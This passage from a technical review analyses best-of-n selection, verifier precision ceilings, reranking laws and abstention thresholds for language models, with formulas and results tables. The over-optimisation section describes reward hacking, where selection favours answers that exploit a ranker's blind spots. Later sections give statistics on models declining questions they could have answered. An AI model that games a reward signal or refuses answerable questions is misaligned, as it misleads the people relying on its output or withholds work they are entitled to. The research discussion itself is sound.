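The simplest system to analyse uses a check to accept or reject each candidate. It then returns an accepted candidate at random, or no answer if all are rejected. Iyengar derives an exact formula for how often such a system is right.

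For one question, let *p* be the probability that a candidate is right, τ the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*. The check accepts a candidate, right or wrong, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). It rejects all *n* candidates with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and otherwise the system returns an answer. Each accepted candidate is right with probability *a*/*s*, and picking one at random does not change that. Therefore

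P(right answer) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

Replacing *a* with *s* − *a* in the numerator gives the probability of a wrong answer. As *n* grows, the probability of a right answer approaches *a*/*s*, the precision ceiling.

The table compares an easier question (*p* = 0.4) with a harder one (*p* = 0.05), using a check with τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2.

| Candidates | Easier: right | Easier: wrong | Easier: no answer | Harder: right | Harder: wrong | Harder: no answer |
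|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 4.5% | 19.0% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 18.2% | 27.0% | 7.9% | 33.5% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 24.0% | 3.8% | 14.1% | 59.7% | 26.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% | 6.9% |
| Limit | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 19.1% | 80.9% | 0% |

The system usually declines to answer the harder question when it has one candidate, but answers 93% of the time when it has ten. An accepted answer to this question is wrong 81% of the time, regardless of the number of candidates. Extra candidates give the check more chances to accept an answer, so more sampling on hard questions can turn abstentions into hallucinations.

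If the two questions are equally common, 57% of the answers the system returns are right with one candidate and 48% with ten. As the number of candidates grows, the harder question accounts for a larger share of the returned answers.

The ceiling also equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/τ)), so for a given question it depends only on the ratio of *f* to τ. On the harder question, a check that accepted every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 19% to 21%. Raising it to 75% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 20% to 1.6%.

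The ceiling matters less when there are few candidates. Iyengar proves that false acceptances reduce the share of right answers by at most *n* × *f*, compared with a check that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong answer. If *f* is 0.1%, the share falls by at most one percentage point with ten candidates.

Majority voting levels off for a different reason. It fails on every problem where the model's most common answer is wrong. On the 128 MATH problems discussed earlier, voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples stays near 43% accuracy while coverage reaches 98%.

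### Returning the top-scoring candidate

In best-of-*n* selection, the highest score tends to rise as the number of candidates grows. With many candidates, accuracy therefore depends on the fraction of the highest-scoring answers that are correct.

To calculate it, Iyengar divides the scores into bands. Let *R* be the probability that a candidate falls in a given band or a lower one, and *R′* the probability that it falls in a lower one. The top candidate then comes from that band with probability *R*ⁿ − *R′*ⁿ, and it is right as often as any other candidate in the band. Suppose a ranker scores a model's answers to one question like this:

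| Score | Right answers, as share of all samples | Wrong answers, as share of all samples | Share of band that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| High | 29% | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 10% | 51% | 16% |

A single sample is right 40% of the time. Accuracy rises to 67% with six candidates, then falls to 55% with 16 and 29% with 64, and approaches 25% as more are added. Wrong answers with very high scores are rare, so small pools seldom contain one. With 64 candidates, 93% of pools contain at least one answer from the top score band, and the system returns an answer from that band.

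This ranker's within-question AUROC of 0.78 looks respectable because a flaw that affects 4% of the samples barely changes it. The same effect may explain why choosing by the combined Weaver score worked well on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, express the limit using the ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold changes. If the curve starts at zero, the limit depends on its slope there, where the threshold is strictest. In the example, 2.5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones score very high, so the slope is 0.5 and the limit is

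0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Accuracy with few candidates depends mostly on the other end of the ROC curve, where the threshold is lenient, so results from small pools cannot show what will happen with large ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early improvement is usually compatible both with no further gains and with eventual perfect accuracy, even if the curve has the usual concave shape. On one school arithmetic question, they found that verifiers that performed alike at first diverged widely as the number of samples grew.

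They also compared best-of-*n* with rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a candidate's score passes a threshold. Under weak assumptions, rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of draws, but both methods approach the same limit. Rejection sampling is also harder to run in parallel, and its number of draws is unpredictable.

### When an imperfect ranker can remove all errors

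*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) proves that the error rate can fall to zero even with an imperfect ranker. This result rests on a different assumption about the ranker's mistakes than the precision ceiling does, so the two do not contradict each other.

Imagine the *n* candidates in their true order, with all the right answers ahead of the wrong ones. In the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings, the probability that the ranker returns the candidate in a given place shrinks by a constant factor θ from each place to the next. If *k* candidates are right, the ranker returns a wrong one with probability (θᵏ − θⁿ)/(1 − θⁿ). Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

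P(error) = ((1 − *p* + θ*p*)ⁿ − θⁿ) / (1 − θⁿ)

For the harder question, with *p* = 0.05 and θ = 0.5, the error rate falls from 78% with ten candidates to 8% with 100. The fixed check would be wrong 81% of the time with 100 candidates.

With θ = 0.5, the ranker picks one of the ten best candidates 99.9% of the time, whether the pool holds 20 or 2,000. Once the pool contains a dozen right answers, the ranker almost always picks one of them. But finding one of the ten best among 2,000 is much harder than among 20, so keeping θ constant means assuming that the ranker can make finer distinctions near the top as the pool grows. A check with a constant false acceptance rate cannot do this, because it accepts more wrong answers from a larger pool. In terms of scores, the Mallows model assumes that precision approaches 100% at the top of the range, so its result is consistent with the rule for top-score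 selection.

A ranker that chooses better than random can still have a high error rate, even with many candidates. Farinhas and colleagues describe one whose probability of choosing a candidate falls linearly from the best to the worst. As the pool grows, its error rate approaches the square of the generator's, so a 60% error rate falls to 36%, but a 95% error rate falls only to about 90%.

They also prove that errors vanish under a weaker model, Zipf-Mandelbrot, in which bad picks are more common than under Mallows. They fitted this model to code written by DeepSeek-Coder 7B, with up to 200 candidates per problem, and to medical translations by TowerInstruct 13B, with up to 50. The curves matched new data reasonably well. However, they acknowledge that there is no simple way to tell whether a real ranker follows either model, and a good fit up to 200 candidates does not establish what happens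 as the number grows without limit.

Even when errors vanish as candidates are added, differences in difficulty between problems can slow the decline, as they do for coverage. In the coding test, the fitted error rate of an oracle fell in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.31</sup>, so halving the remaining failures takes about nine times as many candidates.

### When false answers have a cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances on programming problems. They used the original tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept programs, and much larger sets of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt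 by GPT-4o.

This can be consistent with Iyengar's measurements, described earlier, in which wrong programs by stronger models passed the original tests more often. Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so a larger share of their accepted programs can still be right. Suppose the tests accept every right program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its accepted programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are right. Selecting among the weak model's programs with these tests therefore can't raise its accuracy above 88%, which is still below the strong model's 90% on a first attempt.

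Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to returning a correct program, 0 to returning no program, and a penalty between 0 and 8 to returning a wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they assigned no penalty to computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was above 1, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

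The two questions in the first table show why the best number of candidates can be small. Suppose the two are equally common, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer loses one. The average score is 0.048 with one candidate and 0.054 with two, then falls, and is negative from six onwards. The first few candidates are enough to find right answers to most of the easier questions, and later ones mainly add wrong answers to the harder ones.

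In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check had accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one. Human experts then reviewed some of the accepted solutions. They judged 28% to be false positives for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two model judges showed the same trend but flagged far fewer solutions, 24% and 13% in the group needing five to eight attempts. Rao and colleagues describe these false positives as lucky guesses, in which flawed reasoning leads to the correct answer, so they matter most to a user who relies on the working as well as the result.

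### Over-optimisation

Choosing the highest score favours anything that raises the score, including the ranker's mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's quality and a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one and independent of each other. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but only half of that gain is quality. Quality still improves in this case, but it declines when the highest scores go mainly to answers with a flaw that the ranker misses, as in the example with three score bands. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

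*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Other reward models, called proxies, learned from the gold model's preferences. As a proxy chose from more candidates, the gold score of its choices first rose and then levelled off or fell. Reinforcement learning against the proxy produced a similar pattern.

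The experiments measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's outputs and the model's ordinary outputs. This is the average, over the system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. For best-of-*n*, it can be calculated from each answer's percentile *u* in the score distribution. Ordinary samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the top scorer among *n* has density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln *u* over top scorers is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

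ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for four candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. It assumes that no two candidates are the same. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero however many samples the system draws.

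A large *n* can be unsafe even though this bound grows slowly. Selection can make any particular answer up to *n* times as likely, which is enough for a rare kind of flaw to appear in most outputs. In the three-band example, answers with very high scores make up 4% of ordinary samples but 93% of the system's outputs when it chooses among 64 candidates.

How much selection a ranker can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough rule for how much selection improves the gold score. The gain grows in proportion to

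√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the ranker and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, stronger selection brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √ln *M* by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score. This close fit is encouraging because the theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas a real ranker can generalise. But the gold score measures preference, not truth, so the rule may not describe factual accuracy as well.

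### Penalising unusual answers

One remedy is to distrust high scores for answers unlike those on which the ranker is reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network reproduces them less accurately for unusual responses, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The system then ranks candidates by

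adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network needs only prompts and sampled responses, not labels. At the ICLR conference in 2026, Yu and colleagues presented this as the reverse of curiosity, a method in reinforcement learning that rewards a system for finding situations it cannot predict.

They tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the second network only on school arithmetic (GSM8K), but also tested on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 candidates.

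| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. But on the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferring typical answers.

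Some of the benefit of penalizing unusual answers may also come from format. On one question, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong solution that did not present its answer as instructed, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom of the ranking. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the required format from near the bottom to first place. A rule-based check could reject badly formatted answers with less computation. The penalty also cannot catch a common misconception, and it could reject a correct answer that the model rarely produces.

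### Which errors remain

Removing errors can increase the share of remaining errors that are hard to spot. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a ranker removes 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. That leaves 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, so the share of subtle errors rises from 50% to 80%.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, tested whether training against hallucination has this effect in models that describe images. They had 65 volunteers check claims against pictures. Five people assessed each item, with a 20-second limit. Most people notice when a caption calls a cloudy sky clear, but have more trouble telling that a boat described as wooden is made of something else.

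The researchers trained two versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Training for the first rewarded only correct answers, and training for the second also gave larger penalties for errors on items the volunteers had often misjudged. Ten people then looked at 100 hallucinated descriptions from each version.

| Version | Accuracy on test questions | Hallucinations that people detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 70.0% |
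| Trained for accuracy only | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained with larger penalties for subtle errors | 79.0% | 77.2% |

Training for accuracy alone reduced errors but made the remaining ones harder to detect. Users might still have been better off. If the detection rates also applied to the test questions, undetected errors would have fallen from about 12% of answers to 9%, and to 5% with the larger penalties. These estimates are rough because people judged image descriptions, not answers to the test questions, and saw only 100 descriptions per version.

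Pang and colleagues studied training, but a ranker that misses subtle errors should have a similar effect in best-of-*n* selection. Their results suggest giving such errors extra weight when training a ranker, if someone has measured how often people miss them.

### Choosing the number of candidates from a labelled pilot

The best number of candidates depends on how hard the questions are and which errors the ranker misses, so developers have to measure it. Iyengar proposes a pilot in which developers take a set of questions with known answers, draw perhaps 8 to 64 samples for each, and record which samples the check accepts. A program called SPLIT uses the results to estimate how difficulty and acceptance rates vary between questions. It then predicts the accuracy of different combinations of models, sample counts and checks, and chooses the best one within a given budget.

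On questions outside the pilot, SPLIT's choices were within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choices in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not allow even one sample from it. When choosing among proposed software fixes, the planner used no check with one candidate, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more.

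SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options correctly. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, yet its choices lost only about half a point. For top-score selection in the software test, a simple curve fitted to the pilot results had an average forecasting error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for SPLIT. The result of top-score selection depends heavily on a few of the highest-scoring candidates, and a small pilot contains few of them.

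A system that chooses at random among accepted candidates can instead stop at the first one, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be right. On programming problems, stopping early gave about the same accuracy with 5–25% less computation.

Iyengar counts a wrong answer and no answer equally as failures, which favours drawing more candidates. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, developers can use the same pilot to maximise right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one. They should run the pilot with the generator they intend to use. When Iyengar used the oldest software-engineering systems to predict the results of later ones, small pilots badly underestimated how many problems the later systems would solve.

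## Declining to answer when no candidate is good enough

Best-of-*n* selection always returns its highest-scoring candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. In the tests by Xi and colleagues described earlier, about three quarters of SimpleQA questions had no right answer among Qwen3-14B's 32 samples. Even a perfect ranker would have returned a false answer to each of those questions unless it could decline.

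### How sure the system should be

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *L* points and declining scores zero. If the top candidate is right with probability *p*, returning it earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so that is the threshold for answering.

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Threshold for answering | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
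|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The right value of *L* depends on how the answers will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

Applying this threshold requires a calibrated score, which ranking does not. If a ranker gives its top candidates a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, a system with *L* = 3 will return them and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. The score must also be calibrated for the number of candidates. In the earlier example of an easier and a harder question, 57% of the returned answers were right with one candidate but only 48% with ten. If *L* = 1, returning an accepted answer gains points on average with one candidate but loses points with ten.

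A score that cannot choose between answers to the same question can still work well for deciding when to decline. The earlier detector could only separate the easy question from the hard one, but a system that uses it to answer only the easy question is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% if it answers both.

### An experiment with two answers

Kalai and colleagues used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to test a simple way of declining to answer. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it replied "I don't know".

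The published scores include both accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, so the error rate is the difference between the two. The table compares the models' ordinary answers with the results of the consistency check.

| Model | Right, ordinary | Right, with check | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 30% |
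| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, so it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. It lowered every model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest drop in errors, perhaps because it already declined about a third of the questions without the check. Many of the remaining errors are probably wrong answers that the model gave twice, which a consistency check cannot catch.

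In another condition, Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should always make their best guess. Each model then picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether the two agreed. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points: from 71% to 73% for Gemini, 50% to 51% for GPT-5, 49% to 51% for Grok and 46% to 47% for Claude.

With two answers per question, declining avoided 10 to 32 errors per hundred questions, while choosing between the answers avoided only one or two. The comparison puts selection at some disadvantage, because choosing between two answers helps only when exactly one is right, and the judge had no training for the task. Selection could avoid more errors with more candidates and a trained ranker.

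### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a benchmark's scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, the model should decline when it is less than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark can then measure how much a model knows and how well it adjusts to the scoring rule.

In the earlier comparison of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's earlier score was lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

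With open rubrics, the two-answer method improved the scores of all four larger models at every penalty tested. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that declines well when told the scoring rule may still guess when a user just asks a question.

Models also don't always follow the rules they are given. The four models generally declined more often as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, however, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by declining every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence changed little as the penalty rose, and that they kept answering even when declining would have given a higher expected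 score.

Gemma 3 27B was more responsive in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, declining more often as the stated threshold rose. With no threshold stated, it tended to answer only when its confidence was above about 39%, which would be the right policy if the penalty for an error were about 0.6 points.

These results suggest that ordinary code should compare a score with the threshold, rather than leaving the decision to the generator. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which results improved when a threshold was applied afterwards to the model's stated confidence. It also cites an exception in which models trained for one particular penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

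### Error rate against share answered

Developers can also choose a cut-off without calibrated scores by testing the system on questions with known answers. They sort the questions by the score of the returned answer, calculate what the error rate would be if the system answered only the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plot error against the share answered. Many papers call this share "coverage", which is different from the chance that a pool contains a right answer.

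Suppose a system answers ten questions, and the answers ranked fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth by score are wrong.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Total score, *L* = 1 | Total score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Top 6 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| Top 8 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| All 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

The threshold applies to each additional answer, not to the average of all the answers given. With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%. If the model answers six questions, 83% of its answers are right, but it would score higher by answering only the first three, because the next three answers are right only 67% of the time.

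GopherCite, the system that supports its answers with exact quotations, uses its reward model's score both to pick the best candidate and to decide whether to return it. If the best candidate scores below a fixed cut-off, the system replies "I don't know". Menick and colleagues found that when GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions instead of all of them, the share of its answers that raters judged plausible and supported rose from 80% to more than 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to more than 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score worked better for deciding when to decline than the generator's probability for the answer.

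Declining also discarded many good answers. Answering 100 questions from Natural Questions gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while declining 30 of them leaves about 63 good and 7 bad. This avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On ELI5, declining 30 of 100 questions avoids about 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. These estimates are rough because the tests were small.

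### Conformal abstention

A cut-off that meets a target on the test questions may miss it on new ones by chance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to guarantee a limit on errors.

In their main experiments, a Gemini Pro model gave one answer at temperature zero and ten more at a higher temperature. The score was the number of those ten that matched the first answer in meaning. The developer chooses a limit α on the error rate and uses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

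(*W* + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ α

where *m* is the number of labelled questions and *W* is how many of them the system would answer wrongly. With 100 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, *W* can be at most 9. With ten questions and a limit of 5%, even *W* = 0 gives 9%, so the system has to decline everything.

The added 1 covers the case where the system also gets the new question wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, an assumption called exchangeability, it is equally likely to be any of the *m* + 1 questions, so the chance that it is one of the errors is at most α. The assumption fails if users start asking about other subjects. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that lets the error rate exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested stricter versions that hold with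 95% probability, but one of these declined every question even with 300 labelled examples.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The table shows average results with the largest labelled sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when someone could have visited a place) and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column divides the error rate by the share of questions answered, which gives the share of the system's answers that were wrong.

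| Questions | Limit | Score used | Wrong, share of all questions | Declined | Wrong, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Number of matches | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Log-probability of the answer | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Model's estimate of the number of matches | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Model's estimate of the number of matches | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
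| TriviaQA | 10% | Number of matches | 0% | 100% | None given |

Counting matches worked well on Temporal Sequences, although the automatic grading there could understate the error rate by up to 5 percentage points. On TriviaQA, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% halved the number of wrong answers, but only because the system answered far fewer questions. A slightly larger share of the answers it still gave were wrong.

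In the last row, the system declined every question because too many answers were wrong even when all ten samples matched. This is probably because the model sometimes repeats the same false answer across samples, an error that semantic entropy also misses. Conformal methods can keep errors within the limit using any score, but if the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the system will have to decline most questions.

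### Training a model to check itself

Sampling ten extra answers takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train the model to check its own answer before replying. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, VeriFY, in *Do I Really Know?*. For each training question, the model gives an answer, and a stronger model writes a related question that tests it, for example by rephrasing the original. The model answers this second question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again. If a judge decides that the first and last answers agree, the training example ends with the answer. Otherwise, it ends with an abstention.

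Many of these examples contain false answers, which the model could learn to repeat. One version of VeriFY therefore computes the training loss only on the text after the last false answer. Everything before that point remains in the model's input.

The researchers compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, while self-consistency declines when sampled answers disagree. The researchers counted an abstention as unnecessary if the original model had answered the question correctly, although some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, with the net score per hundred questions for three values of *L*.

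| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined unnecessarily | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 | Score, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 55 | 11 | −121 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 57 | 44 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 63 | 40 | −28 |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 65 | 45 | −15 |

VeriFY scores highest when the penalty for an error, *L*, is one or three points, but only slightly higher than self-consistency at *L* = 1 and knowledge probing at *L* = 3. At *L* = 9, knowledge probing scores highest, even though it declines many questions that the model could have answered. Whether a model declines too often therefore depends on the penalty for an error.

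Unnecessary refusals can be much more common in smaller models. With Qwen2.5-3B, self-consistency cut wrong answers from 40.5% to 1.7%, but right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%. VeriFY kept right answers at 52.2% and reduced wrong answers to 19.1%.

Other training methods reduce errors but leave more questions unanswered. *REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on its draft and then decide whether to answer. This reduced a measure of hallucination by 58–72% on reasoning benchmarks, and the model still answered 86–91% of questions on average. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains models with search tools to decline when they cannot find the answer. The share of attempted answers that were right rose by up to 10.3 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell slightly.

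The benefits of VeriFY shrink on harder questions. On HotpotQA, which was not part of the training data, 46% of the answers Gemma-2-9B gave were wrong after training, compared with 56% before. The training examples also need to suit the model. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by a Qwen model, it almost stopped declining to answer.

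## Measured effects of selection on error rates

How much selection reduces errors depends heavily on what the selector can check an answer against: a source text, a database of facts, a worked solution, or only the candidates themselves.

### With a source text

Summaries, translations and replies based on a document have a source text, so a selector can check each candidate against it. In the first tests, in 2019, Tobias Falke and colleagues used entailment models to rerank machine-written summaries and found that this helped little or did harm.

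Selection gave better results in translation. A hallucinated translation is largely unrelated to the original, for example a sentence about friendly staff where the original describes the view from a window. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues took 200 German sentences, most of which a small translation model had got wrong. They generated ten new English translations of each by randomly switching off parts of the network during translation.

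The researchers compared three methods for selecting a translation. LaBSE measures how close the German and English sentences are in meaning, and COMET-QE estimates translation quality. ALTI uses the translation model's internal activity to measure how much each translation depended on the German text. Three people then judged the translations in random order.

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
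| Original translation | 20% |
| Chosen by ALTI | 49% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 54% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 56% |

All three selectors also cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The difference between LaBSE and COMET-QE in correct translations could easily be due to chance. The gains from selection are much larger than a user would see on ordinary text, because 80% of the original translations in the test were faulty.

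In grounded dialogue, a model must base its reply on a given passage. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, sampled five replies from each of four small models and selected either the reply with the highest average log-probability per token or the one that agreed best with the others according to an entailment model. Neither method compares the reply with the passage, but the passage is part of the generator's input, so the generator's probabilities partly reflect it.

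With the smallest model, GPT2-small, and ordinary sampling, choosing the reply by probability raised the share of faithful replies on the FaithDial test from 83.4% to 95.6%, while choosing by agreement raised it to 89.9%. On two other sets of conversations, choosing by probability raised the share from 32.1% to 46.3% and from 12.4% to 16.5%.

The gains were smaller with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies during generation. In a few cases, selection made the results slightly worse; for example, the share of faithful replies from OpenLlama-3B on one test fell from 44.1% to 41.9%. Beam search already favours probable replies, so choosing by probability likely adds less.

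A classifier graded the replies only for faithfulness, so a reply that copied the passage would pass even if it did not answer the other speaker. GopherCite is stronger evidence because people judged whether its answers were both plausible and supported, and selecting among 64 candidates still raised the share that met both criteria by 20 to 30 percentage points.

### With a database of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between people, places and things. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (Salnikov, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, to choose between candidate answers to factual questions. For each candidate, a program finds the shortest paths in the graph between it and the things named in the question.

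In one example, the question is which star of *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The graph links Leonardo DiCaprio to the film as a cast member and to the city as his birthplace. The program turns these links into text, and a small trained ranker takes the text and the question as input. A wrong candidate would usually have longer or less relevant paths.

The table shows how often the top answer was right on Mintaka, a set of complex factual questions. T5-Large is older and much smaller than Mistral 7B. The judges are language models that received instructions but no training for the task.

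| Method | Answers from T5-Large | Answers from Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's first choice | 24.0% | 46.6% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 42.3% |
| Trained ranker without the graph | 36.6% | 50.9% |
| Trained ranker with the graph | 39.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge, without the graph | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| Mistral as judge, without the graph | 24.4% | 38.4% |

The trained ranker improved accuracy, but the graph contributed little of the gain. Without the graph, the ranker improved T5-Large's accuracy by 12.7 points, and the graph added another 2.3. For Mistral, the graph added only 0.6 points. The Qwen judge did slightly worse when it also received the text from the graph.

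Qwen can probably answer many questions that T5-Large cannot, so it may have generated its own answers and then picked the candidates that matched them. Comparing the accuracy of its choices with that of its direct answers would show how much selection adds. The Mistral judge lowered the accuracy of Mistral's answers by 8 points, so prompting a model to choose can be less accurate than accepting the generator's first choice.

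The test conditions favoured the graph. Salnikov and colleagues gave the program the correct Wikidata entries for the things named in each question. They also left out yes-or-no and counting questions, whose answers have no entry in the graph.

For both generators, the best rankers placed a right answer among their top three for about 63% of questions, so oracle selection would score at least that much. The ranker with the graph therefore closed at most 38% of the gap between the generator's first choice and the oracle for T5-Large, and at most 30% for Mistral.

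### On reasoning problems

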